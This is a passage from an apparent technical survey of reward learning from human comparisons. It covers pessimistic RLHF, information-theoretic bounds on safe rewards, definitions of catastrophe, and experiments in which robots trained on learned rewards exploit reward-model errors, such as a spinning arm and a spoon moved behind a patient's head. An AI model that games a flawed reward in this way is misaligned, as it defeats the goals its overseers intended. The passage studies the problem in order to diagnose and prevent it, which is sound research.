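Both can be true because average error weights the error on each behaviour by that behaviour's probability. If a behaviour makes up one in a million test cases, the average error can be 0.001 even when the error on that behaviour is 1,000. To guarantee an error below 0.1 on it, the average would have to be below one in ten million. No average, however low, can guarantee a small error on a behaviour that never appears in the data.

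Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, calculate how strict a limit on errors would have to be to rule out catastrophic values in a world with finitely many states. People assign each state a value from 0 to 1, and the agent's values differ from theirs in at most a share β of states. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if increasing optimisation drives the human value of the result down to the lowest available, whatever method of optimisation the agent uses. If people value no state at exactly 1 and do not value all states equally, some catastrophic set of values stays within the limit whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which is enough to allow one error. The agent can give the worst state a value of 1 and agree with people about every other state.

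One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. An agent that values the crash at 1 and agrees with people about the other three is wrong about only a quarter of the states, but it will cause the crash. With 20 switches there are over a million states, and ruling out such an agent would require an error rate below one in a million. If people regard some states as perfect, the error rate can be higher, because the agent must also be wrong about all of those states. In a continuous version that ignores small disagreements, an agent with catastrophic values can pass however strict the check is.

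These worst-case results show that a dangerous reward can pass the check, but not how likely training is to produce one. A training algorithm that favours simple rules might never produce values that are right everywhere except at the crash. The chatbot example is more worrying because a weight on length is simple and training from zero reliably produces it.

### Pessimism about poorly covered behaviour

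If developers cannot remove the ambiguity, they can take it into account when choosing a policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways of using the same labels. The first finds the best-fitting reward and optimises it. The second, which the paper calls pessimism, also considers rewards that fit nearly as well, and chooses the policy whose lowest score across all of them is highest.

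In a constructed case with four actions, optimising the best-fitting reward fails. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the two that matter have true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward | Comparisons, out of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | One with a₂ |
| a₄ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | None |

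Only the single comparison between a₂ and a₃ gives information about feature 1. The judge wrongly prefers a₂ with probability 0.27, and when this happens the best-fitting weight on feature 1 is positive. The optimiser then chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 compared with a₄, the best action. More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ do not help, because both have the same value of feature 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays at or above 0.1 however large n is.

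The pessimistic method scores a policy as

(φ̄ − v) · θ̂ − B × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄ − v)‖

Here φ̄ is the policy's average features, v is a reference point and θ̂ is the best-fitting set of weights. The first term is the estimated reward relative to the reference, and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. Σ is the average of Δφ Δφᵀ over the comparisons, so it is larger in directions where the labelled options differed more often. B shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation possible when some direction has no data.

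With a₃ as the reference, action a₄ differs only in feature 2, which n − 1 comparisons have measured, so the penalty on a₄ shrinks as n grows. Action a₁ also differs in feature 1, which only one comparison has measured, so its penalty does not shrink. The pessimistic method's loss falls in proportion to 1/√n, even though no comparison included a₄.

The guarantee depends on a coverage condition. For the best policy, the quantity

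‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄ − v)‖

must stay below some fixed limit. This means that the comparisons must measure the features that distinguish the best policy from the reference, but they do not have to cover every bad policy. If the best policy is poorly covered, the same theorem gives a guarantee relative to any other policy that is well covered. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under the coverage condition, no method can improve on the pessimistic one's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor.

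In the chatbot example with no disagreements, suppose the data show that the two weights add up to 1, but each could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. If the reference is a wrong answer of one paragraph, a correct answer of two paragraphs is worth exactly 1 more, whatever the split. A wrong answer of three paragraphs could be worth as much as 1 less than the reference, and a correct answer of one paragraph could be worth as much as 0.5 less, so the pessimistic method rejects both. The method avoids the mistake by choosing only the kind of answer judges preferred in training, so it misses any better answers of other kinds.

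The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For more complicated rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that does not vanish with more data. Their algorithm also cannot be applied directly to a neural network that learns its own features. They see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a rough substitute for it, since the penalty keeps the policy near behaviour that the data probably cover. Experiments are needed to determine how well such substitutes work.

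### How much information a safe reward needs

Pessimism is a way to work with the labels available, but it doesn't tell us how many would be enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (March 2026) studied how much information about people's goals a reward must contain before a very capable agent can optimise it safely. They consider rewards that depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. An outcome is a whole history, such as everything a power company's software will record while an AI agent maintains it. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected learned reward.

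The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could produce it. Marklund and colleagues average this over the environments the agent might face. A specific history is usually very hard to attain, because much of it depends on events the agent does not control.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference levels. One is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or people's goals. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm, so this level can be fairly high. The other, which we call the uninformed level u, is the average true reward of a capable agent that optimises a reward unrelated to people's goals, plus half a standard deviation. They expect u to be low, because such an agent might rearrange the world in ways that people would hate. The safety threshold V lies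 between the two levels, and average performance below V counts as catastrophic.

Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the mutual information between the true reward and the learned one. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. If the agent's average performance reaches V, then

information ≥ (1 / a) × D(V, u)

where a is the highest average attainability of any outcome, and

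D(V, u) = V log₂(V / u) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) / (1 − u))

D measures how much an event's probability has to change to go from u to V. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable.

### Why the bound holds

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the proof with a special case. Each outcome is safe with probability u, and its reward is 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. They sort the outcomes at random into L groups. Only one group, also chosen at random, will be attainable, so each outcome has attainability 1/L. The designer has to fix the learned reward before anyone knows which group will be attainable.

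1. Whichever group turns out to be attainable, the agent picks the outcome in it with the highest learned reward. In effect, the learned reward nominates one outcome from each group.
2. A nominee chosen without information is safe with probability u. Raising that probability to V takes at least D(V, u) bits of information about the group's true rewards.
3. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group says nothing about another. The designer has to supply the bits for each group separately.
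4. The designer could make some nominees safer than others. But D curves upwards, so reaching an average of V this way takes at least as much information as treating all the groups alike.

The total is at least L × D(V, u), and L = 1/a, which gives the bound. The designer in effect writes a contingency plan with an entry for every group, although the agent will use only one entry.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the uninformed level is 0.01, and the highest attainability is one in a million. D is then about 2.33 bits, so a safe reward must carry at least 2.3 million bits. A binary label carries at most one bit, so if the labels were the only source of information, the designer would need at least 2.3 million of them, about 14 times the size of HH-RLHF. If judges choose the better option only 73% of the time, each label carries at most 0.16 bits, and the minimum rises to about 15 million.

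The minimum number of bits is much more sensitive to attainability than to the uninformed level. Lowering the uninformed level tenfold, to 0.001, raises the minimum from 2.3 million bits to about 4 million. Raising attainability to one in a thousand lowers the minimum to about 2,300 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a real coding agent might need a plan covering millions or billions of outcomes, but this is an informal estimate.

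### Generalisation between outcomes

Neither people nor reward models learn about each outcome separately. Theorem 2 accounts for this in a simple way by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound has the same form, but a is now the highest attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the probability that a capable agent can bring about at least one outcome in it. A cell is at least as attainable as any single outcome in it, so the bound can only stay the same or fall.

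Marklund and colleagues doubt that it falls far. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, where the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, grouping them makes no difference.

But the answer depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the chance that any of them is attainable is still one in a million, and the bound is still 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one is, and the bound falls to about 3.7 bits. Real cells presumably lie somewhere between these cases, but the theorem does not show where.

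### Limited optimisation

In Theorem 3, Marklund and colleagues prove that even a learned reward with very little information can be useful if the agent does not optimise it too hard. The agent starts from a random choice among the best policies available without information, then raises the probability of policies that the learned reward favours, subject to a KL penalty for moving away from the starting mixture. For any limit on information, however small, there is some learned reward and some strength of optimisation that improves on the starting mixture, provided that the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in true value.

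The proof uses a learned reward equal to η times the true reward plus random noise, where η is small. The initial rate of improvement under optimisation is η times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive whenever the policies differ, but it can be tiny. If two equally likely policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6 and η is 0.1, the rate is only 0.001 per unit of optimisation strength. The theorem also does not establish when a developer should stop optimising.

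*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the point where further optimisation lowers the true reward, and a method for maximising the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain. Cross and colleagues also favour limiting optimisation, and point to quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring share of actions instead of always taking the top one.

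### A revised definition of catastrophe

The uninformed level in Theorem 1 depends on what a capable agent would do with an unrelated goal. In November 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy abandoned this earlier approach of theirs because its validity relied on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. Their replacement, set out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), does not require predicting such an agent's behaviour.

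It has two new reference values. Baseline value is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the expected true reward of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with people's preferences and is as simple as possible to describe. One simple sequence picks every state at random. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if it is no higher than

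η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

An η of 1 means losing everything that makes the baseline better than an unrelated world, and 0.5 means losing half of it. A robot that knocks over a vase does only slightly worse than the baseline, so it counts as catastrophic only for a tiny η. A malicious agent could push performance below that of an unrelated world.

The researchers calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares, where people want to be near one square and avoid another. People have already moved fairly close to the good square and keep moving towards it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from expected further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

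Because losing points on a grid is not a catastrophe, they also discuss the building game Minecraft. A player has spent a long time building a city, and the orthogonal value corresponds to a world of randomly arranged blocks. The program for random blocks needs only 12 symbols of Python, and they argue that no program that short could describe anything like a desirable city. This argument is informal and depends on using an ordinary programming language.

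The new definition is a better measure of harm, but it does not strengthen the earlier bound. Theorem 1 still uses the old reference levels, and the figure of 2.3 million bits does not apply to the new ones.

### How much depends on independence

The most important assumption in Theorem 1 is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Its effect is clearest in a chatbot that receives one of a million equally likely prompts, where each outcome is a prompt together with a reply. The chatbot cannot choose its prompt, so no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. With the same threshold and uninformed level as before, the theorem requires about 2.3 bits for every prompt.

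People who want correct arithmetic in one reply usually want it in the next, so learning what they want for one prompt tells us something about others. If a single rule such as "correct replies are good" settled every case, there would be only two cells, correct replies and incorrect ones, and the chatbot could nearly always reach the correct cell. The minimum would then be a few bits for all the prompts together. Reward models are useful only because human preferences have this kind of structure. The bound for independent outcomes assumes that each prompt tells us nothing about any other, so it is a poor estimate of how many labels a real reward model needs.

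Structure still does not remove the danger. In the chatbot example, correctness and length are both simple rules that apply to every prompt, and the reward model learns the wrong one and generalises it well. The worst-case result of Cross and colleagues does not assume independence, but it shows only that dangerous rewards exist. Theorem 1 reaches the stronger conclusion that every reward with too little information fails on average, but only under an assumption that real preferences violate.

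The assumption that the true reward is independent of what is attainable is also doubtful. In their November paper, Marklund and colleagues point out that the world already contains information about what people want. People have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, and they evolved to need the oxygen in the air. For an agent that starts in such a world, many of the outcomes that are easy to reach may be good. The agent could also learn about people's goals from what they have built.

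Theorem 1 also assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment. This assumption accounts for the entire factor of a million in the example. If the designer could wait to see which group of outcomes was attainable, the special case would require about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the reward as the agent works, by letting people comment on its behaviour and the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This supports the older advice to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. Updating the reward works only if people can give feedback before the agent does something irreversible.

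### What pretraining can supply

A reward model for language usually starts from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. The bound in Theorem 1 applies to all the information that reaches the learned reward, whatever its source, so the comparisons do not have to supply all of it. The total of 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, which is small compared with the many gigabytes that a large language model takes up.

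A rough calculation shows how much prior knowledge could help. Suppose pretraining raises the uninformed level from 0.01 to 0.4, so that a reward model with no comparisons would already favour acceptable outcomes fairly often. With the same threshold and attainability, the remaining requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to about 29,000. The calculation still treats outcomes as independent, and nobody has measured the uninformed level for a real model, so the figures only illustrate how large the effect could be.

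Prior knowledge could also reduce the number of labels needed. If pretraining narrowed the possible goals to 1,024, ten perfectly reliable labels could in principle identify the right one, because each could halve the number remaining. But this works only if the possible goals lead to different choices on the pairs that people label. When correctness and length favour the same answer, the label gives no information about which of the two people value, however much the model learned about both in pretraining.

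A model's knowledge of what people value also does not automatically determine what its reward model learns. Suppose correctness and length always agree, as before, but the pretrained model represents correctness three times as strongly, so that in each pair the correctness input differs by 3 and the length input by 1. If both weights start at zero, training makes them proportional to these differences. Each feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its input, so correctness counts nine times as much as a paragraph of length, and a wrong answer must be more than nine paragraphs longer to score higher than a correct one. If the model instead represents length three times as strongly, one extra paragraph counts nine times as much as correctness. Pretraining can therefore help or hurt, depending on which features it makes prominent, and mathematics alone cannot determine which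 happens in a real language model.

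## Experiments on simulated control tasks where the true reward is known

Researchers can prove mathematically that a dangerous reward fits the comparisons, but they need experiments to measure how readily training finds one. Simulated control tasks suit these experiments because the true reward is a formula in the simulator's code. Researchers can use this formula to label as many comparisons as they like, hide it while the reward model and policy train, and then use it to judge the result.

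### Five tasks and three sizes of dataset

Tien and colleagues' study, which produced the feeding robot, is the most systematic of this kind. It has three main tasks. In Reacher, a flat arm with two joints has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. Further tests use Lunar Lander, a simulated landing craft, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner.

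The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it acting with varying amounts of randomness, from none to completely random. They then paired every run with every other and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better. Forty runs gave 780 pairs, 120 gave 7,140, and 324 gave 52,326. The largest dataset has 67 times as many pairs as the smallest but only about eight times as many runs, all from the same kind of noisy expert, so the extra pairs added little new coverage.

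A small neural network learned to predict the labels. One policy then trained for a million steps on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The results are averages over three training runs. Test accuracy is the share of 1,770 new comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly.

| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
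| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 83% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5% | 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97% |

More comparisons helped a lot in Feeding but hardly at all in the other two tasks. In Reacher, the largest dataset produced the lowest true return, −42.7, compared with −13.3 for the smallest dataset and −5.6 for the policy trained on the true reward. Lunar Lander has no measure of success, but its policies also had very low true returns at every dataset size.

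In all four of these tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward behaved badly but still received a higher learned reward than the expert, so the problem was in the reward model. With the largest Feeding dataset, the learned reward was 277 for the trained policy and 124 for the expert, whereas the true reward was −27 for the trained policy and 129 for the expert.

### What the reward models had learned

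Reacher's true reward depends only on the arm's distance from the target and a penalty for using force. The reward model also received the speed of the joints as an input. In the training runs, faster movement correlated with slightly higher reward, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. An optimised arm can spin much faster than the arms in the comparisons, and at those speeds the speed term outweighed everything else, as the length term did in the chatbot example. The policy therefore folded the arm and spun it. The reward model's test accuracy looked good because it correctly scored an arm that folded without spinning lower than one that reached the target.

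In Feeding, the reward model's inputs gave the spoon's position relative to the mouth as signed coordinates. The network needed to compute the absolute distance itself, but it relied on a signed coordinate instead. Tien and colleagues examined the gradient of the learned reward, which is how much the reward changes when one input changes slightly. A correct reward's gradient would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth. The learned reward's gradient stayed almost constant, so the reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the head.

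The Itch Scratching model made the same mistake with one coordinate and also rewarded movement of two arm joints. The robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch. A successful scratch requires contact, a change in the point of contact and limited force, all at once. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs did not fix the problem. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. The network already had the information needed to calculate this but lacked a convenient feature for it. The researchers suspect that it learned simpler cues that held throughout a run.

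### HalfCheetah, where more data corrected the reward

HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs. The expert earned a true return of 3,447.

| Comparisons | Learned reward of trained policy | Learned reward of expert | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 2,968 |
| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 1,237 |

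With 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored the worse policy above the expert, as in the other tasks. With 7,140 it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the expert clearly higher. Yet the policy trained with the reward from the largest dataset had the lowest true return, mainly because the optimiser failed to find behaviour that the reward model scored highly. Judging the reward models by these returns alone would therefore wrongly rank the one from the largest dataset last. Tien and colleagues expect that more careful tuning would have produced a good policy, but they did not test this.

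### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels, hidden information and model size

The researchers then varied four things that could make misidentification more likely.

**Irrelevant inputs.** In Reacher, performance worsened almost in proportion to the number of inputs that don't affect the true reward, and removing all of them improved it drastically. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input there, the spoon's relative position, does affect the true reward. In related work, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* reduces such errors by using the transitivity of preferences, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reduces them by attaching reasons to labels.

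**Noisy labels.** The researchers simulated judges who chose between runs with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, gave earlier steps less weight, skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, or picked the wrong run 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while policies got much worse. The Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled only about 3% of pairs, yet a larger dataset from this judge appeared to lead to worse performance, which is surprising because extra labels ought to average out random noise. The study generally averaged results over only a few training runs, so chance may have played a part.

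In one version of Feeding, neither the reward model nor the policy could see what happened to the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, and a reward model with the full view led to 97% success. The policy could therefore do the task without the hidden information, but the reward model needed it to learn the goal. The 97% is far above the 60% in the main results, which suggests that outcomes in this task are sensitive to details of the setup.

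**Model size.** Larger reward models did worse when trained on 780 comparisons. Their validation accuracy also fell, so checking it would have revealed the problem. With 52,326 comparisons, performance on Feeding improved steadily as the model grew, while performance on Reacher improved at first and then fell below that of the smallest model.

Apart from those small-data cases, validation accuracy did not reliably predict policy quality. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

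### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training a policy is a slow way to test a reward function, and a good result can be misleading. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. The policy still chooses A, and the error appears only when A becomes unavailable. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing reward functions directly, using a measure called the EPIC distance.

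The first step removes potential shaping, the kind of change to a reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. It replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

In this formula, s is a state, a is an action, s′ is the next state, and E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any shaping term in R also appears in the average with the opposite sign, so it cancels, leaving at most a constant.

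The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. A small distance also limits the harm that optimisation can do. For finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the wrong reward is at most

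16 K ‖R‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that K times the coverage distribution's probability for any transition is at least the probability that an optimal policy for either reward makes that transition at a given time. If the optimised policy does something that the coverage distribution omits, no finite K exists and there is no guarantee.

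In the simplified feeding robot example, the distance between the true and mistaken rewards depends heavily on the choice of coverage. The true reward is −|d| and the mistaken one is −d, where d is the spoon's position. Both depend only on where the spoon ends up, so the first step only subtracts a constant. For positions 1, 2 and 3 cm in front of the mouth, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. For positions 1, 2 and 3 cm behind it, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. Another reward model that is roughly right everywhere but slightly noisy might have a distance of 0.1 in both places. The mistaken model would look better than this one on the training positions but far worse behind the head.

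Tien and colleagues found the same reversal in their trained models. They measured each model's EPIC distance from the true reward on states from the comparisons, and again on states that policies visited while optimising the learned reward.

| Reward model | Distance on comparison states | Distance on states visited in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
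| Labels from a perfect judge | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels from a Bradley-Terry judge | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All relevant inputs visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network matched the true reward slightly better on familiar states, but its distance of 0.707 on unfamiliar states means its scores there had no correlation with the true reward. The small difference between the two judges also reversed. There was no reversal when the food was hidden. The model in that case was poor even on the comparison states, so the distance revealed the problem before any policy was trained.

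Measuring how far a reward is from the true one can miss a serious error if it is done on the wrong states. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for PointMaze, a task in which an agent goes round a wall to a goal. The reward was correct except near one rarely visited place, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Policies trained on it had returns of about −30, compared with about −5 for the true reward. In the same task, a reward they learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.1 or less on all three coverage distributions, and policies trained on it did about as well as those trained on the true reward, even after the researchers moved the wall.

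*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that, because EPIC covers transitions broadly, its first step queries the learned reward on transitions outside the training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's general type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC is still useful in experiments for locating errors in the learned reward, but outside experiments developers usually lack the true reward needed to calculate it.

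### A penalty for leaving the training data

Because reward models may fail on unfamiliar states, Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for visiting them, but performance got worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the training comparisons from those that an optimised policy produced. They used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two distributions and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10.

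The classifier was learned and stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the policy could exploit errors in it as well as in the reward model. Developers calculate the usual penalty for language models from the exact probabilities that the two policies give to each response, so the failure in these robot tasks is weak evidence against that penalty.

In a preliminary trial, the researchers also kept adding comparisons from the latest policy. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten new runs, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and updated the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly.

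### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

A policy that trains alongside its reward model can do well even if the finished reward model is bad. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing learned rewards and training new policies on them from scratch. The paper calls the original policy the sampler, because it supplies the clips for comparison, and the new policy the relearner.

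In HalfCheetah, the researchers kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 but varied the sampler's total training between 1 million and 8 million steps. Longer training improved the sampler but made the relearners worse. Based on the clips, the researchers hypothesize that the relearners get too little guidance on how to go from bad running to good. A new policy starts out bad and needs that guidance, but a well-trained sampler mostly produces good running, so the comparisons include few examples of the change.

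Their result complicates the advice to collect comparisons from the current policy. Such comparisons keep the reward model accurate for that policy, but can leave it with poor coverage of how a policy behaves early in training. The other HalfCheetah experiment also suggests this. Tien and colleagues used runs that ranged from expert to random, and with 7,140 or more comparisons their learned reward no longer clearly favoured the wrong policy. However, the two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

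In a small grid world, an agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms, and samplers rarely enter the other. Single neural networks sometimes scored squares in the rarely visited room higher than any square in the correct one. Some relearners went there and earned almost nothing, while others did better than their samplers. In an even simpler grid world, training samplers for longer did not noticeably harm relearners.

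The problem also affects rewards learned from demonstrations. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of a method that infers a reward from expert demonstrations. The policies trained alongside these rewards had returns of about −5, as good as with the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards had returns of about −27 and −31. Developers who want only one policy for one environment can keep the policy trained with the reward model and discard the reward model itself. The failure matters when they want to reuse the reward model for a new or more capable system.

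### Looking inside a learned reward

Researchers can also look for mistakes by inspecting a reward model before optimising it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input affects the output. They then used artificial inputs to test their interpretations of the maps. They trained their reward models on exact reward values instead of comparisons, so the labels contained no errors.

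In one grid world, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which it then covers. The reward model took images from before and after each move as input. Its saliency map showed that its output depended mainly on the second image, although the correct rule needs both. The researchers guessed that the model output 1 whenever no goal was visible, and they confirmed this with artificial images. The output was close to 1 when the goal was deleted, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent covered one of them.

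The wrong rule did little harm in a new version of the grid with two goals. The reward model's outputs changed completely, but a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. If the grid had contained an object that deleted all the goals, the same rule would have sent the agent to that object.

The result was similar in the Atari game Seaquest. The map showed that the reward model relied on the on-screen score, which changes when the player earns a point. When the researchers hid the score, the model's output became much noisier. A policy trained on that noisy output still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the corresponding totals were 712 and 1,746.

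Saliency maps thus show what a reward model depends on, but not whether this will matter to a policy. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs without affecting behaviour, whereas behaviour changes completely if the scores of the two best outcomes are swapped, even though the outputs barely differ. Tien and colleagues also measured how widely each input varied during an optimised run, which is a useful check. In Reacher, the reward model's weight on speed was small, and it looked dangerous only when considered alongside the enormous speeds that the spinning arm reached.

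### Larger studies from 2026

Recent experiments have used human labels, harder tasks and larger models. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), the robot searches for plans with high learned reward as it acts, rather than training a policy on that reward. It starts from a policy that imitates the labelled behaviour. At each step, a program tries 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan in the simulator, scores them with the reward model, and gives each a weight proportional to exp(score / λ). The robot then carries out the first action of the weighted average of these plans. A lower λ means harder search, because the highest-scoring plans get more of the weight. Bakshi and Bose also ran the same search with the true reward, to separate errors in the reward model from weaknesses in the search.

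| Task and labels | Imitated policy alone | Gentle search, learned reward | Hard search, learned reward | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
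| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

All the figures are true returns. In every row, searching harder with the learned reward lowered the true return. The failure on Hopper, a one-legged robot, is partly one of capability, because search with the true reward also did badly there. The search covers only 20 steps ahead, so it misses later falls.

For the drawer task, one of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true returns, and 97.6% of the choices agreed with the true ranking. The reward model trained on these labels had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 97%, but with hard search the robot did not open the drawer in any of 20 runs. The failure seems to come from the 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. When all 300 pairs were labelled using the true reward, the robot opened the drawer in six of ten runs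 with hard search, and removing 55 random pairs gave the same result. When only the pairs that the researcher had been able to decide were labelled this way, the robot never opened the drawer. The planner has to choose between very similar plans, so it depends on the close comparisons that people find hardest.

The number of labels needed varied by task. In the drawer task, search stopped hurting performance at around 1,200 synthetic labels, and with 2,000 it beat the imitated policy. In the plate task, hard search still cut the return from 977 to 319 with 2,000 labels. In the window-opening task, search helped at every number of labels tested.

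A short formula explains why held-out accuracy did not predict these results. For gentle search, the expected gain in true return is approximately

√2 × ρ × σ × d

where ρ is the correlation between learned and true returns among the planner's own candidate plans, σ is the spread of their true returns, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. The reward model trained on 500 drawer labels predicted 88% of held-out comparisons, but its ρ was only 0.07. Bakshi and Bose also found that moving half of those 500 labels to the planner's own behaviour raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. This is more encouraging than the preliminary trial with repeated labelling in Reacher and Feeding.

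In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 251.7 million parameters to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet. Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, scored the robot from camera images and a written instruction. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised the success rate by 13.9 points and barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer openings.

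The main diagnostic test in Reacher and Feeding was whether the reward model scored the bad behaviour above the good. Robometer passes this test here, with average scores of 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer. But the initial policy's attempts averaged only 0.32 overall, because most achieved little. Optimisation replaces low-scoring attempts with higher-scoring ones, including wrong-drawer openings. If every attempt had the average score of its type, optimisation with a KL penalty of strength 0.5 would, by the exponential formula, raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer openings from 14% to 23%.

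Overall, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but it scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer opening only 54% of the time. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. It recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object, which would improve the training data's coverage.

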